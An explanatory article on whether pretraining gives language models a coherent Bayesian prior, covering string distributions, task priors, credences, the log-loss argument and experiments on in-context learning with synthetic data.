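# Does pretraining give a language model a coherent Bayesian prior?

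## What would it mean for a language model to have a prior?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. Large language models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, an algorithm runs the network over an enormous collection of text, compares its predicted probabilities at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. A network that has had only this training is a base model. To produce text, software draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a prompt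 asking who directed *Fight Club*, where the first draw may yield "David" and the second, with "David" now part of the input, "Fincher".

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to a task from examples or evidence in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt contains no statement of the task, and a biography could just as well continue with Curie's profession.

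On one account, a language model predicts text as if it started with a rough estimate of what kinds of text exist and how common each kind is. The prompt narrows down the kind, and the model predicts the next words accordingly. The initial estimate, learned in pretraining, would be the model's *prior*. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining gives a model a prior, partly because they use the word for different things.

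### Bayes' rule and a list of words

A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before the evidence at hand comes into account. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the distribution over hypotheses given the evidence. For evidence e and a finite set of hypotheses h,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) × P(h′)

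where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posterior add up to 1. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, points out that this is an identity relating probabilities on a specified domain. Somebody has to fix the list of hypotheses first, and the rule does not supply it.

Suppose that 80% of the word lists in a corpus are shopping lists (kind A) and 20% are lists of fruit (kind B). A prompt opens with three fruits, which is nine times as likely under B as under A.

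| Kind of list | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.20 | 9 | 1.80 | 0.69 |

The posterior column shows each product divided by their total, 2.60. Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the posterior, so the prompt's actual probability under either kind can be arbitrarily small.

Suppose the next word would be "plum" with probability 0.10 if the list is of kind A and 0.50 if it is of kind B. The Bayesian forecast, called the posterior predictive, is the average of these two probabilities weighted by the posterior, which gives 0.31 × 0.10 + 0.69 × 0.50, or about 0.38. The forecaster never has to decide which kind of list it is. If the next word is "plum", the forecaster repeats the same arithmetic with 31% and 69% as the new prior, and the probability of kind B rises to about 92%.

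Pretraining scores forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what occurred. With base-2 logarithms, which measure loss in bits, a forecast of 0.38 for "plum" has a log loss of about 1.41 when "plum" appears, whereas a forecaster who knew that the list was of kind B would have a log loss of exactly 1. KL divergence is the extra log loss to expect from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. If the list is of kind B and the only question is whether the next word is "plum", the true probabilities are 50–50, the forecast is 38–62, and the KL divergence is about 0.045 bits. That is much less than the extra 0.41 bits lost when "plum" appears, because the 38–62 forecast does better than the informed one whenever another word appears. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) explain in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that choosing weights to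 minimise expected log loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data's distribution over sequences to the model's, because the two differ only by the unpredictability of the data, which no choice of weights can change.

"The model's prior" can refer to the probabilities of whole texts, a distribution over hidden tasks, or degrees of belief in propositions. Probabilities are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability, so that one distribution can represent them all. Coherence requires something different for each meaning of "prior".

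### The string distribution

Multiply a model's next-token probabilities together and the result is a probability for an entire text:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

with one more factor for a special end-of-text token. This assignment of probabilities to whole token sequences is the model's string distribution. The usage is old. In speech recognition, as *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* explains, a decoder looks for the sentence that best combines two things: how well it accounts for the recorded sound, and how probable it was as a sentence to begin with. Engineers called the second component the language model. In that setting a language model did not have a prior; it was one.

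The chain rule of probability, the product formula above, guarantees that this object is a valid distribution. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every text is exactly two tokens long, a next-token model has to supply three probabilities, and any three numbers between 0 and 1 will do. Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.6, and the second is a with probability 0.5 after an a and 0.9 after a b. Then aa and ab each have probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, ba has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and bb has 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. These four probabilities sum to 1.

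(More directly, the probability of ba is 0.4 × 0.9, the chance of starting with b times the chance that a follows it.) The probabilities of all strings of any fixed length also sum to 1. The last token's probabilities sum to 1 whatever came before, so adding them up removes that factor from the total, and repeating the step removes each earlier factor in turn.

Young, Chen and You (2023) point out in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* that a joint distribution over texts of length L, with V possible tokens, has V^L − 1 free numbers, and that a next-token model supplies exactly that many. Even an untrained next-token model therefore cannot contradict itself in this respect. Masked language models, which fill in gaps using the text on both sides, have no such guarantee. In the two-token example, a masked model supplies four free numbers (each position given the other), but a joint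 distribution has only three, so the four can conflict. Such conflicts occur in practice. When the same multiple-choice question was masked in two different ways, UL2-20B, a masked model from Google, gave different answers 14% of the time on average.

One technical gap is that a model may have some chance of never stopping, in which case the probabilities of all finite texts add up to less than one. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy model that can never end a text once it has produced a "b", and its finite texts have a total probability of only one third. The paper also proves that the total is one for language models built on the transformer, the network design behind today's large models.

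Conditioning on a prompt is just as safe. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines the next-token probability as a ratio: the probability that a text begins with the prompt plus that token, over the probability that it begins with the prompt. So when a model reads a prompt and forecasts the rest, it conditions its string distribution exactly as probability theory prescribes. It could hardly do otherwise. (User settings complicate this slightly. Temperature, which sharpens or flattens the forecasts, yields a different string distribution for each value; Keeling and Street suggest the value used in training as the natural choice.)

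A model's distribution over strings is coherent, but that does not make it sensible. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would be sensitive to the probability of the answer, even on tasks with a single correct answer. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report this effect in GPT-4, now an old model. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Since even a network with random weights would have a coherent distribution over strings, the dispute over whether models have coherent priors has to be about the other two senses.

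### The task prior

Xie and colleagues assume that each document in a corpus is produced in two steps. A hidden "concept" is drawn from a prior, and the concept then generates the document. In the example above, the concept is the kind of list. A task prior is a distribution over such hidden tasks or sources. To say that a model has one is to say that its forecasts after any prompt match the posterior predictive that this prior implies.

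Having a particular prior restricts how a forecaster's predictions can change with the data. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses two priors over a coin's probability of heads. Under the first, that probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. Under the second, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Before the first toss, both priors give a 50% forecast of heads. After ten heads in a row, the first gives just under 80%, and further heads can't raise it above 80%. The second gives 11/12, about 92%, and keeps rising with further heads. A forecaster that followed the first pattern for some sequences and the second for others, with nothing in the tosses to explain the switch, would have neither prior.

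Coherence in this sense requires all the forecasts to follow from a single distribution over sources. Without some limit on what counts as a source, every next-token model would meet this requirement, because each complete text could be its own source and the model's distribution over texts would serve as the prior. The claim that a model has a coherent prior therefore has content only for hypotheses simpler than the texts they generate, such as a coin's bias or the relation between a person and a nationality. Whether forecasts alone can imply such hypotheses depends on conditions such as exchangeability (reordering the items leaves a sequence's probability unchanged) and the martingale property (given the data so far, the forecast for every later item equals the forecast for the next one).

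The model's task prior may also differ from the true proportions in its training data. In the list example, the true proportion in the corpus is 80%, but a trained network might predict as if it were 70%. This is why Aswadi and colleagues ask which prior a trained transformer has "internalized", even in experiments where they chose the training prior.

A network can have a task prior without storing it explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" inference. Training does the heavy computation once, and the network then approximates the map from prompt to forecast that Bayes' rule would define, without applying the rule to an explicit list of hypotheses. Claims about a network's forecasts therefore need different evidence from claims about how it computes them. Feder and Urbanke note of their own experiments that agreement in loss does not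 establish that a network computes a posterior.

### Credences in propositions

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, however the proposition is worded. When people ask what probability a model assigns to rain tomorrow, or to a drug working when there is no trial data yet, they usually mean a prior in this sense.

A language model's next-token probabilities concern which token will appear in a text, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a way to derive credences from these probabilities. The model is asked "Is it the case that p?", and its credence in p is the total probability of replies that amount to yes, divided by the total for replies that amount to yes or no. If the yes-like replies have 0.45, the no-like replies 0.15 and evasions the remaining 0.40, the credence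 is 0.75. Keeling and Street reject a formula of this form because it discards replies such as "probably" or "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition, and because its result changes when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out deliberately because they consider a comment on one's own certainty separate from assent. This answers the objection about discarded replies better than the one about wording. Other methods avoid the formula by asking the model to state a percentage or by counting its answers over many trials.

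The chain rule does not guarantee that these credences are coherent, however they are obtained. "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry in Oslo tomorrow?" are different prompts, and nothing in the string distribution ties the probability of "yes" after one to the probability of "yes" after the other. If the resulting credences are 0.6 and 0.5, the string distribution is still valid, but the credences sum to 1.1 for two outcomes of which exactly one will happen. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) shows the problem in the traditional way, with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss. Someone with these credences should be willing to pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry, and would then have spent 1.1 to collect exactly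 1.

De Finetti's coherence theorem, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies to language models, provides an exact test of coherence. A finite set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss. One can check this without knowing whether the events occur. The test covers more than the probabilities of an event and its opposite. For example, Ku and colleagues list the identity P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

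Whether a model counts as coherent depends on which of its answers are required to fit together. Filbry and colleagues distinguish answers given in separate chats from answers given within one chat. If the model has one set of credences, a single distribution should represent its answers across separate chats. Consistency within one chat is a weaker test, because the earlier answers are part of the prompt and the model can fit later ones to them. *Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing a role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model's answers should agree across roles. When evidence arrives, the model's new credences should also be the ones that Bayes' rule derives from its old ones.

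*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models are sequence models and that nobody explicitly trains them to keep a coherent system of probabilities over propositions. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the standard of coherence applies to base models at all. Base models learn to imitate text by writers who contradict one another, so a faithful imitation should contain the contradictions too.

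### Tasks and weights

A prior over tasks is different from a prior over network weights. A Bayesian treatment of the network would assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights, then use the training text to update those probabilities to a posterior. Ordinary pretraining starts from one random setting and changes it in many small steps, ending at another single setting. In the list example, the corpus frequencies of 80% and 20% affect the weights during training. The shift to 31% and 69% happens later, while the network processes a prompt and its weights stay fixed.

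A model trained in small gradient steps can therefore forecast as a Bayesian would even if that training is not Bayesian updating. Wu similarly notes that when a trained model approximates Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, this does not show that its training was Bayesian conditionalization over weights.

Feder and Urbanke assign a kind of prior to the untrained network, since a randomly initialised architecture makes some predictors easier to reach than others. They distinguish it from the prior over sources by the kind of loss associated with each. Across training sequences, the network incurs loss because it has to learn the right predictor, and the amount depends on the architecture. Within a single sequence, even a perfect predictor incurs loss while the source is uncertain, and the amount depends on how the sources vary. Longer training can reduce the first loss but not the second.

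## Why might next-token training produce Bayesian prediction?

The main argument for a task prior is based on what pretraining rewards, not on how a network works inside. Log loss is lowest, on average, when a model's predictions equal the true conditional probabilities of the text. If hidden sources produced the text, those are posterior predictive probabilities. A perfect learner would therefore predict like a Bayesian whose prior is the mixture of sources in the training data, even if training never specified the sources or Bayes' rule.

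### The log-loss argument

Write p for the distribution that the training texts come from and q for the model's string distribution. Minimising expected log loss amounts to minimising KL(p ‖ q), which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same distribution. Because next-token probabilities multiply to give text probabilities, the divergence splits up into one term for each possible opening s of a text:

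KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × KL(p(next | s) ‖ q(next | s))

Here p(s) is the probability that a text begins with s. The total is zero only if the model forecasts the next token correctly after every opening s with nonzero probability.

Now suppose that each text comes from a hidden source θ, as in the word-list example, and that π(θ) is the prior probability of that source. The probability that a text begins with s is the sum of π(θ) p(s | θ) over the sources. The probability that it begins with s and continues with x is the sum of π(θ) p(s | θ) p(x | s, θ). Dividing the second sum by the first gives

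p(x | s) = Σ P(θ | s) × p(x | s, θ), where P(θ | s) = π(θ) p(s | θ) / Σ π(θ′) p(s | θ′)

The expression for P(θ | s) is Bayes' rule, and the whole formula is the posterior predictive. In the word-list example, a perfect learner gives "plum" a probability of 0.38 after the three fruits because "plum" comes next in 38% of the lists with that opening. Training rewards the learner for matching that frequency.

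Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, says the argument requires a well-defined prior over tasks, a process that generates data from those tasks, log loss as the training loss, and a network flexible enough to approximate the posterior predictive. The argument predates the debate about in-context learning. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) framed training as minimising expected loss on data from a hidden generator.

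### From documents to prompts

A perfect learner predicts well on text like its training text, but a prompt made of worked examples is often quite unlike that text. Xie and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

Xie and colleagues model each document with a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves among hidden states and emits a token at each step. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state and of the token. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". In their model, a concept sets the transition probabilities between states, so the biography concept makes a nationality likely after a name. Pretraining data is a mixture of these hidden Markov models, one for each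 concept, weighted by the prior over concepts.

The examples in a prompt all share one concept, θ*, but each example starts afresh, separated from the last by a delimiter such as a line break. A biography would go from name to nationality to occupation, but the prompt goes from name to nationality and then to another name. The jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is very improbable in a training document. Each example therefore provides evidence about the concept, but the transitions between examples add noise that could favour the wrong concept.

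Xie and colleagues assume that the model has fitted the training distribution exactly. What remains is a mathematical question about how p completes an odd prompt. They compare every rival concept θ with θ*. After n examples, the rival's posterior weight relative to θ* is the ratio of their priors multiplied by exp(n × r), where r is the rival's average log-likelihood advantage per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Their distinguishability condition guarantees that it does. For examples of k tokens, it requires that for every rival

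KL₁(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KLₖ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the average evidence against the rival from each token in an example. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the junctions, where ε_start covers improbable starting states and ε_delim covers differences in how likely the concepts are to produce delimiters.

For example, suppose that each example has ten tokens, that each token contributes 0.5 nats of evidence on average, and that the junction errors come to 2 nats per example. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The rival then loses at least 3 nats per example in the long run, which divides its relative weight by about 20. Five examples at that rate would divide it by more than three million. With three-token examples, the evidence would be 1.5 nats, less than the 2 nats of possible error, and the condition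 would fail.

Xie and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the most probable completion under the pretraining distribution becomes the correct one for the prompt's concept as the number of examples grows without limit. The error rate is then as low as any predictor could achieve. If some other concepts are too similar to θ* to meet the condition, they also produce similar outputs, and under further assumptions the bound on the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. The theorem concerns only the most probable completion, and it requires the prompt's concept to be in the pretraining mixture.

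Later theory removed the need for infinitely many examples. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gave the first guarantees for finite prompts and concluded that in-context learning in such mixtures is more about identifying a task than learning it. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) studies mixtures of different types of regression task, where the model predicts a number. It proves that the ideal Bayesian predictor's error from not knowing the task type falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example favours the true type on average.

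If a prompt identifies a task the model has already learned, wrong labels in its examples should reduce accuracy only slightly, because the inputs, the format and the set of possible answers still indicate the task. A Stanford AI Lab blog post reports a test of this on 12 models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy, whereas replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the labels with random English words, reduced it by up to 16 percentage points. The same post describes GPT-3 learning an artificial task that mapped sports to animals and vegetables to sports, where the labels did matter. A Bayesian account can fit both results if familiar tasks need less evidence. But the random-label result is fairly weak support for that account, which did not predict in advance how much each change would reduce accuracy.

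### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset, GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), to test whether real networks behave like the exact learner in their proof. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts with equal prior weight. They then trained transformers of several sizes and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The prompts had up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each, and the correct answer was always the most probable one, so a perfect predictor would score 100%.

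Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, consistent with the theory. In-context learning failed when the training data came from a single concept. It also failed when the data contained random transitions, so seeing every possible pair of adjacent tokens was not enough. Finally, it failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. These comparisons are good evidence that the mixture structure mattered in this dataset.

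The results for different networks fit less neatly. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, and 64 examples of 10 tokens each, Xie and colleagues obtained the following averages over five training runs:

| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

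The LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but did much better on prompts, so loss on documents did not determine performance on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may have done better because its step-by-step design resembles a hidden Markov model.

The order of the examples mattered too. The researchers took ten sets of four examples and gave the 4-layer transformer each set in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy varied by 10–40% between orders of the same examples. Some variation is compatible with exact inference here, because the hidden state at a delimiter depends on the example before it, and so the exact posterior predictive can depend on order as well. Accuracy figures alone don't reveal how much of the variation exact inference would share. They also can't show whether a network's probabilities match the posterior predictive,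 since a network can rank the right answer first and still be far too confident or too hesitant. (Experiments with transformers trained on simpler task mixtures allow that comparison.)

### Pretraining as empirical Bayes

In the log-loss argument, the prior is a fact about the data. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, describe pretraining as a way of choosing a prior. In textbook Bayesian statistics, an analyst fixes the prior before looking at the data. In empirical Bayes, the analyst fits the prior to the observed data by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the hypotheses, then uses the fitted prior for new cases.

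Take a collection of 800 shopping lists and 200 fruit lists, and suppose for simplicity that nobody could confuse the two kinds after reading a whole list. If the analyst gives fruit lists a prior weight of w, the part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on w is

800 × ln(1 − w) + 200 × ln(w)

which is highest at w = 0.2. Pretraining maximises the same quantity by another route. It raises the probability that the model gives to whole training texts, and if the model has a task prior, that probability is already an average over tasks. Ye and Namkoong conclude that pretraining is equivalent to empirical Bayes, with the difference that it fits the posterior predictives directly and nobody has to write down a prior or a likelihood.

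A prior fitted in this way reflects how common each kind of text is in the corpus, which may differ from how common it is among the prompts people send. The prior weights can also be noticeably wrong even when the average loss is low. A model that behaves as if fruit lists made up 30% of the collection has an extra loss of only about 0.026 nats per list, spread over all the words in it.

Ye and Namkoong restrict their claim to exchangeable units, such as question-and-answer pairs or whole documents, and do not expect the tokens within a text to be exchangeable. For exchangeable units, de Finetti's theorem implies a hidden parameter, and the prior is a distribution over that parameter. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) also accept that text is not exchangeable at the level of syntax, and apply the Bayesian interpretation to a document's topics.

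### Rare prompts

The KL divergence weights the error after each opening s by p(s). Suppose that a model's divergence from the training distribution is 0.001 nats per sequence, which would be a very close fit (on GINC, the 4-layer transformer's loss exceeded the 12-layer one's by 0.17 per token). If a family of prompts makes up one millionth of the data, the average error on what follows those prompts could still be as high as 0.001 / 0.000001, or 1,000 nats. An average error of 10 nats would account for only 1% of the total divergence, but it would ruin the forecasts for those prompts, since the model would typically give the true continuation a probability some 22,000 times too small.

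Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proved that this worry applies in the setting of Xie and colleagues. They start with a mixture of hidden Markov models that does learn in context. For any tolerance and any sufficiently long prompt, they construct another distribution whose KL divergence from the mixture is within the tolerance but whose top answer to the prompt is wrong. It matches the mixture except on a few sequences that end in the prompt's format, where it swaps the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. If those are 0.6 and 0.3, the swap produces a KL divergence of 0.21 nats after that prompt. If the prompt has a probability of one in a million, this adds about 0.0000002 nats to the average.

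Longer prompts widen the gap. Xie and colleagues' theorem needs many examples, but each added example makes the prompt rarer, so training constrains the network least on the long prompts where the theorem about the ideal learner is strongest.

The proof shows that such a distribution exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a network uses the same weights for all prompts and can't easily change its answer to one prompt without changing its answers to similar ones. Wakayama and Suzuki make a version of this point precise for regression. They show that when the inputs in the prompts differ from those in training, the network's departure from the Bayesian answer can grow at most in proportion to the size of the shift, at a rate that depends on how smooth the network and the Bayesian answer are. It is much less clear how to measure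 such a shift for prompts in ordinary language.

Reizinger and colleagues agree that large models learn in context. They attribute this to inductive biases, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. In one experiment they trained a transformer on strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" cannot occur in this language, so its probability is zero and its correct continuation is undefined. Given impossible prompts of eight tokens, the model still balanced the number of a's and b's in 43.7% of its completions. They then trained two more models with an added loss term that encouraged or discouraged balancing. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but balanced at widely different rates.

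Even a network that keeps following Bayes' rule on unfamiliar prompts may predict them badly. An undated research note, *A Research Question*, describes training data from two sources, one that produces a given token two thirds of the time and one that produces it one third of the time, followed by a prompt in which the token makes up about half. If the sources are equally common and the token appears 520 times in 1,000, the odds favor the first source by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion to one, because each appearance doubles them and each absence halves them. The Bayesian forecast is therefore two thirds, although the token's frequency in the prompt suggests a forecast near 52%. A sequence that evenly balanced has a probability below one in 10¹⁹ under the training mixture, so training puts almost no pressure on a network to match the Bayesian forecast there, and the network would predict better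 if it didn't.

In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers depart from the Bayesian answer on such prompts. The transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single source. They could also combine familiar elements in new ways on prompts for which the posterior was undefined. The log-loss argument therefore supports Bayesian prediction most strongly on prompts that resemble common training text, and experiments are needed to find out how models predict on other prompts.

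### Finite networks and copied text

The ideal learner minimises expected loss over the whole distribution of texts, but a real one trains on a finite sample. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) states explicitly that a model achieves the lowest possible loss on that sample by giving each training sequence a probability equal to its observed frequency. Such a model would have memorised the corpus. It would give every other text a probability of zero, and its only "sources" would be individual documents. A network has to generalise beyond its sample to reach the Bayesian answer, and the training loss alone does not require that.

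Wakayama and Suzuki estimate how far a finite network can fall short. Measuring error by squared differences, they split a network's average error into the part that even the ideal Bayesian predictor would incur and a "Bayes gap", the average squared difference between the network's forecasts and the Bayesian ones. For a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention, the gap is at most of the order of

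m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features that the network can learn, d the dimension of an example and α a measure of how smoothly the Bayesian answer varies. A larger network reduces the first term but needs more data to keep the second one small. Longer prompts do nothing for the last term, because more data about the same tasks can't replace exposure to other tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that large models train on so much text that the gap should be negligible, but the bound averages over prompts like those in training and so leaves the problem of rare prompts where it was.

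*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found evidence of such errors in experiments on artificial languages with known probabilities. LSTMs and transformers underestimated the probability of valid sequences, by more for rarer sequences, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed ones. Today's networks are far better fitted, but rare sequences still carry less weight in the loss.

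Recent theory, including *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), still models each training sequence as the product of a single hidden task, but web pages quote, copy and answer one another, and a single page can mix several authors and formats. The identity behind the log-loss argument still applies, because it holds for any mixture and doesn't require the tokens within a text to be independent. However, copying reduces the independent evidence in a corpus of a given size, which weakens guarantees that assume N separate draws. It also changes the prior that a perfect learner would acquire, because an article that appears on a thousand websites counts a thousand times unless duplicates are removed.

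## Do transformers learn the Bayesian answer when the prior is known?

The log-loss argument describes a perfect learner. To find out how close a real network comes, researchers train small transformers on artificial data. They choose a prior over tasks, write a program that draws a task for each training sequence and generates the sequence from that task, and train the network to predict the next item. If the tasks are simple enough, a formula gives the exact posterior predictive after any prompt, and the researchers can compare it with the network's forecast at every position. They can't do this for web text because they don't know its true probabilities. The program can also generate new sequences indefinitely, so a network can't do well just by memorizing earlier ones.

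### Prior-fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this set-up into a practical tool. For most priors, Bayes' rule has no convenient solution, and the standard approximations must be rerun for every new dataset. A prior-fitted network does most of its computation in advance, during training. The training program repeatedly draws a task from the chosen prior, generates a small dataset and hides some of the labels, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the dataset. Müller and colleagues prove, by a version of the log-loss argument, that the expected loss is lowest when the network's forecasts match the exact posterior predictive.

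The first test used a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves for which the exact answer can be computed. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with more training. The second test made the smoothness and scale of the curves uncertain too, which leaves no exact formula. The network achieved a lower log loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

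Müller and colleagues gave the network no information about the position of each example, so reordering a dataset cannot change the forecast, which is what their prior requires. Ordinary language models receive position information, so they would have to learn to ignore order where it doesn't matter.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested transformers that do receive position information and have about 2.7 million weights each. In their tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", the exact posterior is known and there are far too many hypotheses to memorise.

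In one task, a random one-to-one mapping pairs 20 symbols with 20 others. The prompt shows some of the pairs, and the network predicts the partner of a new symbol. The Bayesian forecast gives equal probability to every unused partner. After 15 pairs, five partners remain with a probability of 0.2 each, so the forecast's entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. On 2,000 new mappings, the network's entropy differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. A forecast spread evenly over five wrong symbols would have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the network's forecast and the Bayesian one, which was only about 0.0008 nats.

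There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, too many for a network to memorise. But a network can produce the right forecast by tracking which partners have already appeared, so the result doesn't show that it represents a distribution over mappings.

Another task uses hidden Markov models with five states. Each sequence has new transition and emission probabilities, which are given in a header at the start of the prompt, so only the current state is uncertain. The network has to revise its forecast after each symbol as the state changes. Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences of 20 steps, then tested on longer ones. They also trained a variant whose top two layers had no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier positions.

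| Sequence length | Full network, average entropy error (bits) | Variant (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Both networks look Bayesian for most purposes at the training length, but only the full network still does at 50 steps, so close agreement with the Bayesian answer on familiar prompts is limited evidence about unfamiliar ones. The smallest error is also partly due to tuning. A transformer of almost the same size, which the researchers used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times larger. On a regression task with continuous unknowns, the KL divergence was 0.034 nats, which is a good match but not an exact one.

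An LSTM matched the transformer on the mappings, with an error of 0.009 bits, but failed on the hidden Markov models, with an error of 0.41 bits. In the GINC experiments, by contrast, an LSTM beat every transformer.

In these tasks the network always faces the same type of hypothesis. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) also made the type uncertain. Half of their sequences come from a rotation, which adds the same number to every input modulo 16, and half from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. Two input-output pairs with the same shift are 15 times as likely under a rotation as under an arbitrary mapping, so the posterior probability of a rotation is 15/16, or about 94%. A third such pair raises it to 99.5%.

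With the numbers 0 to 15 as tokens, a small transformer learned to do this with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with symbols whose order changed in every sequence, and listed the order in a header. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million weights also failed, even though the header contained all the information needed and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the symbols are called. When the researchers kept one arbitrary relabelling throughout training, the error fell to 0.009 bits. Changing the symbols also caused no trouble when the types could be told apart without arithmetic, for example by whether applying the mapping twice always returns the original symbol. Training evidently found the Bayesian answer where the computation was easy enough to learn, and we could not have predicted those cases from the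 loss function alone.

### Training on a limited list of tasks

A network can also depart from the Bayesian answer more systematically, by predicting as if it had a different prior. The main evidence is in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023).

In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, each task is a linear regression problem defined by a hidden vector w of eight numbers. An example pairs a random input x with a target y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25, and a prompt contains up to 16 examples. Before training, they drew M values of w from a Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence then used one of these M tasks, with new inputs and new noise. The training prior therefore gives each of the M tasks equal probability, whereas the tasks themselves were drawn from a Gaussian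 prior over all possible tasks.

Each prior implies its own estimate of w. With the training prior, the best estimate is a weighted average of the tasks on the list:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

With the Gaussian prior, it is ridge regression, a least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Suppose w is a single number, the list contains only 1 and 2, and a prompt has ten examples with input 1 and an average target of 1.4. The first formula gives odds of about 55 to 1 for w = 1 and an estimate of 1.02. Ridge regression gives 1.37. With more examples like these, the first estimate settles at 1 and the second at 1.4, so a predictor with the training prior can never learn a task that isn't on its list.

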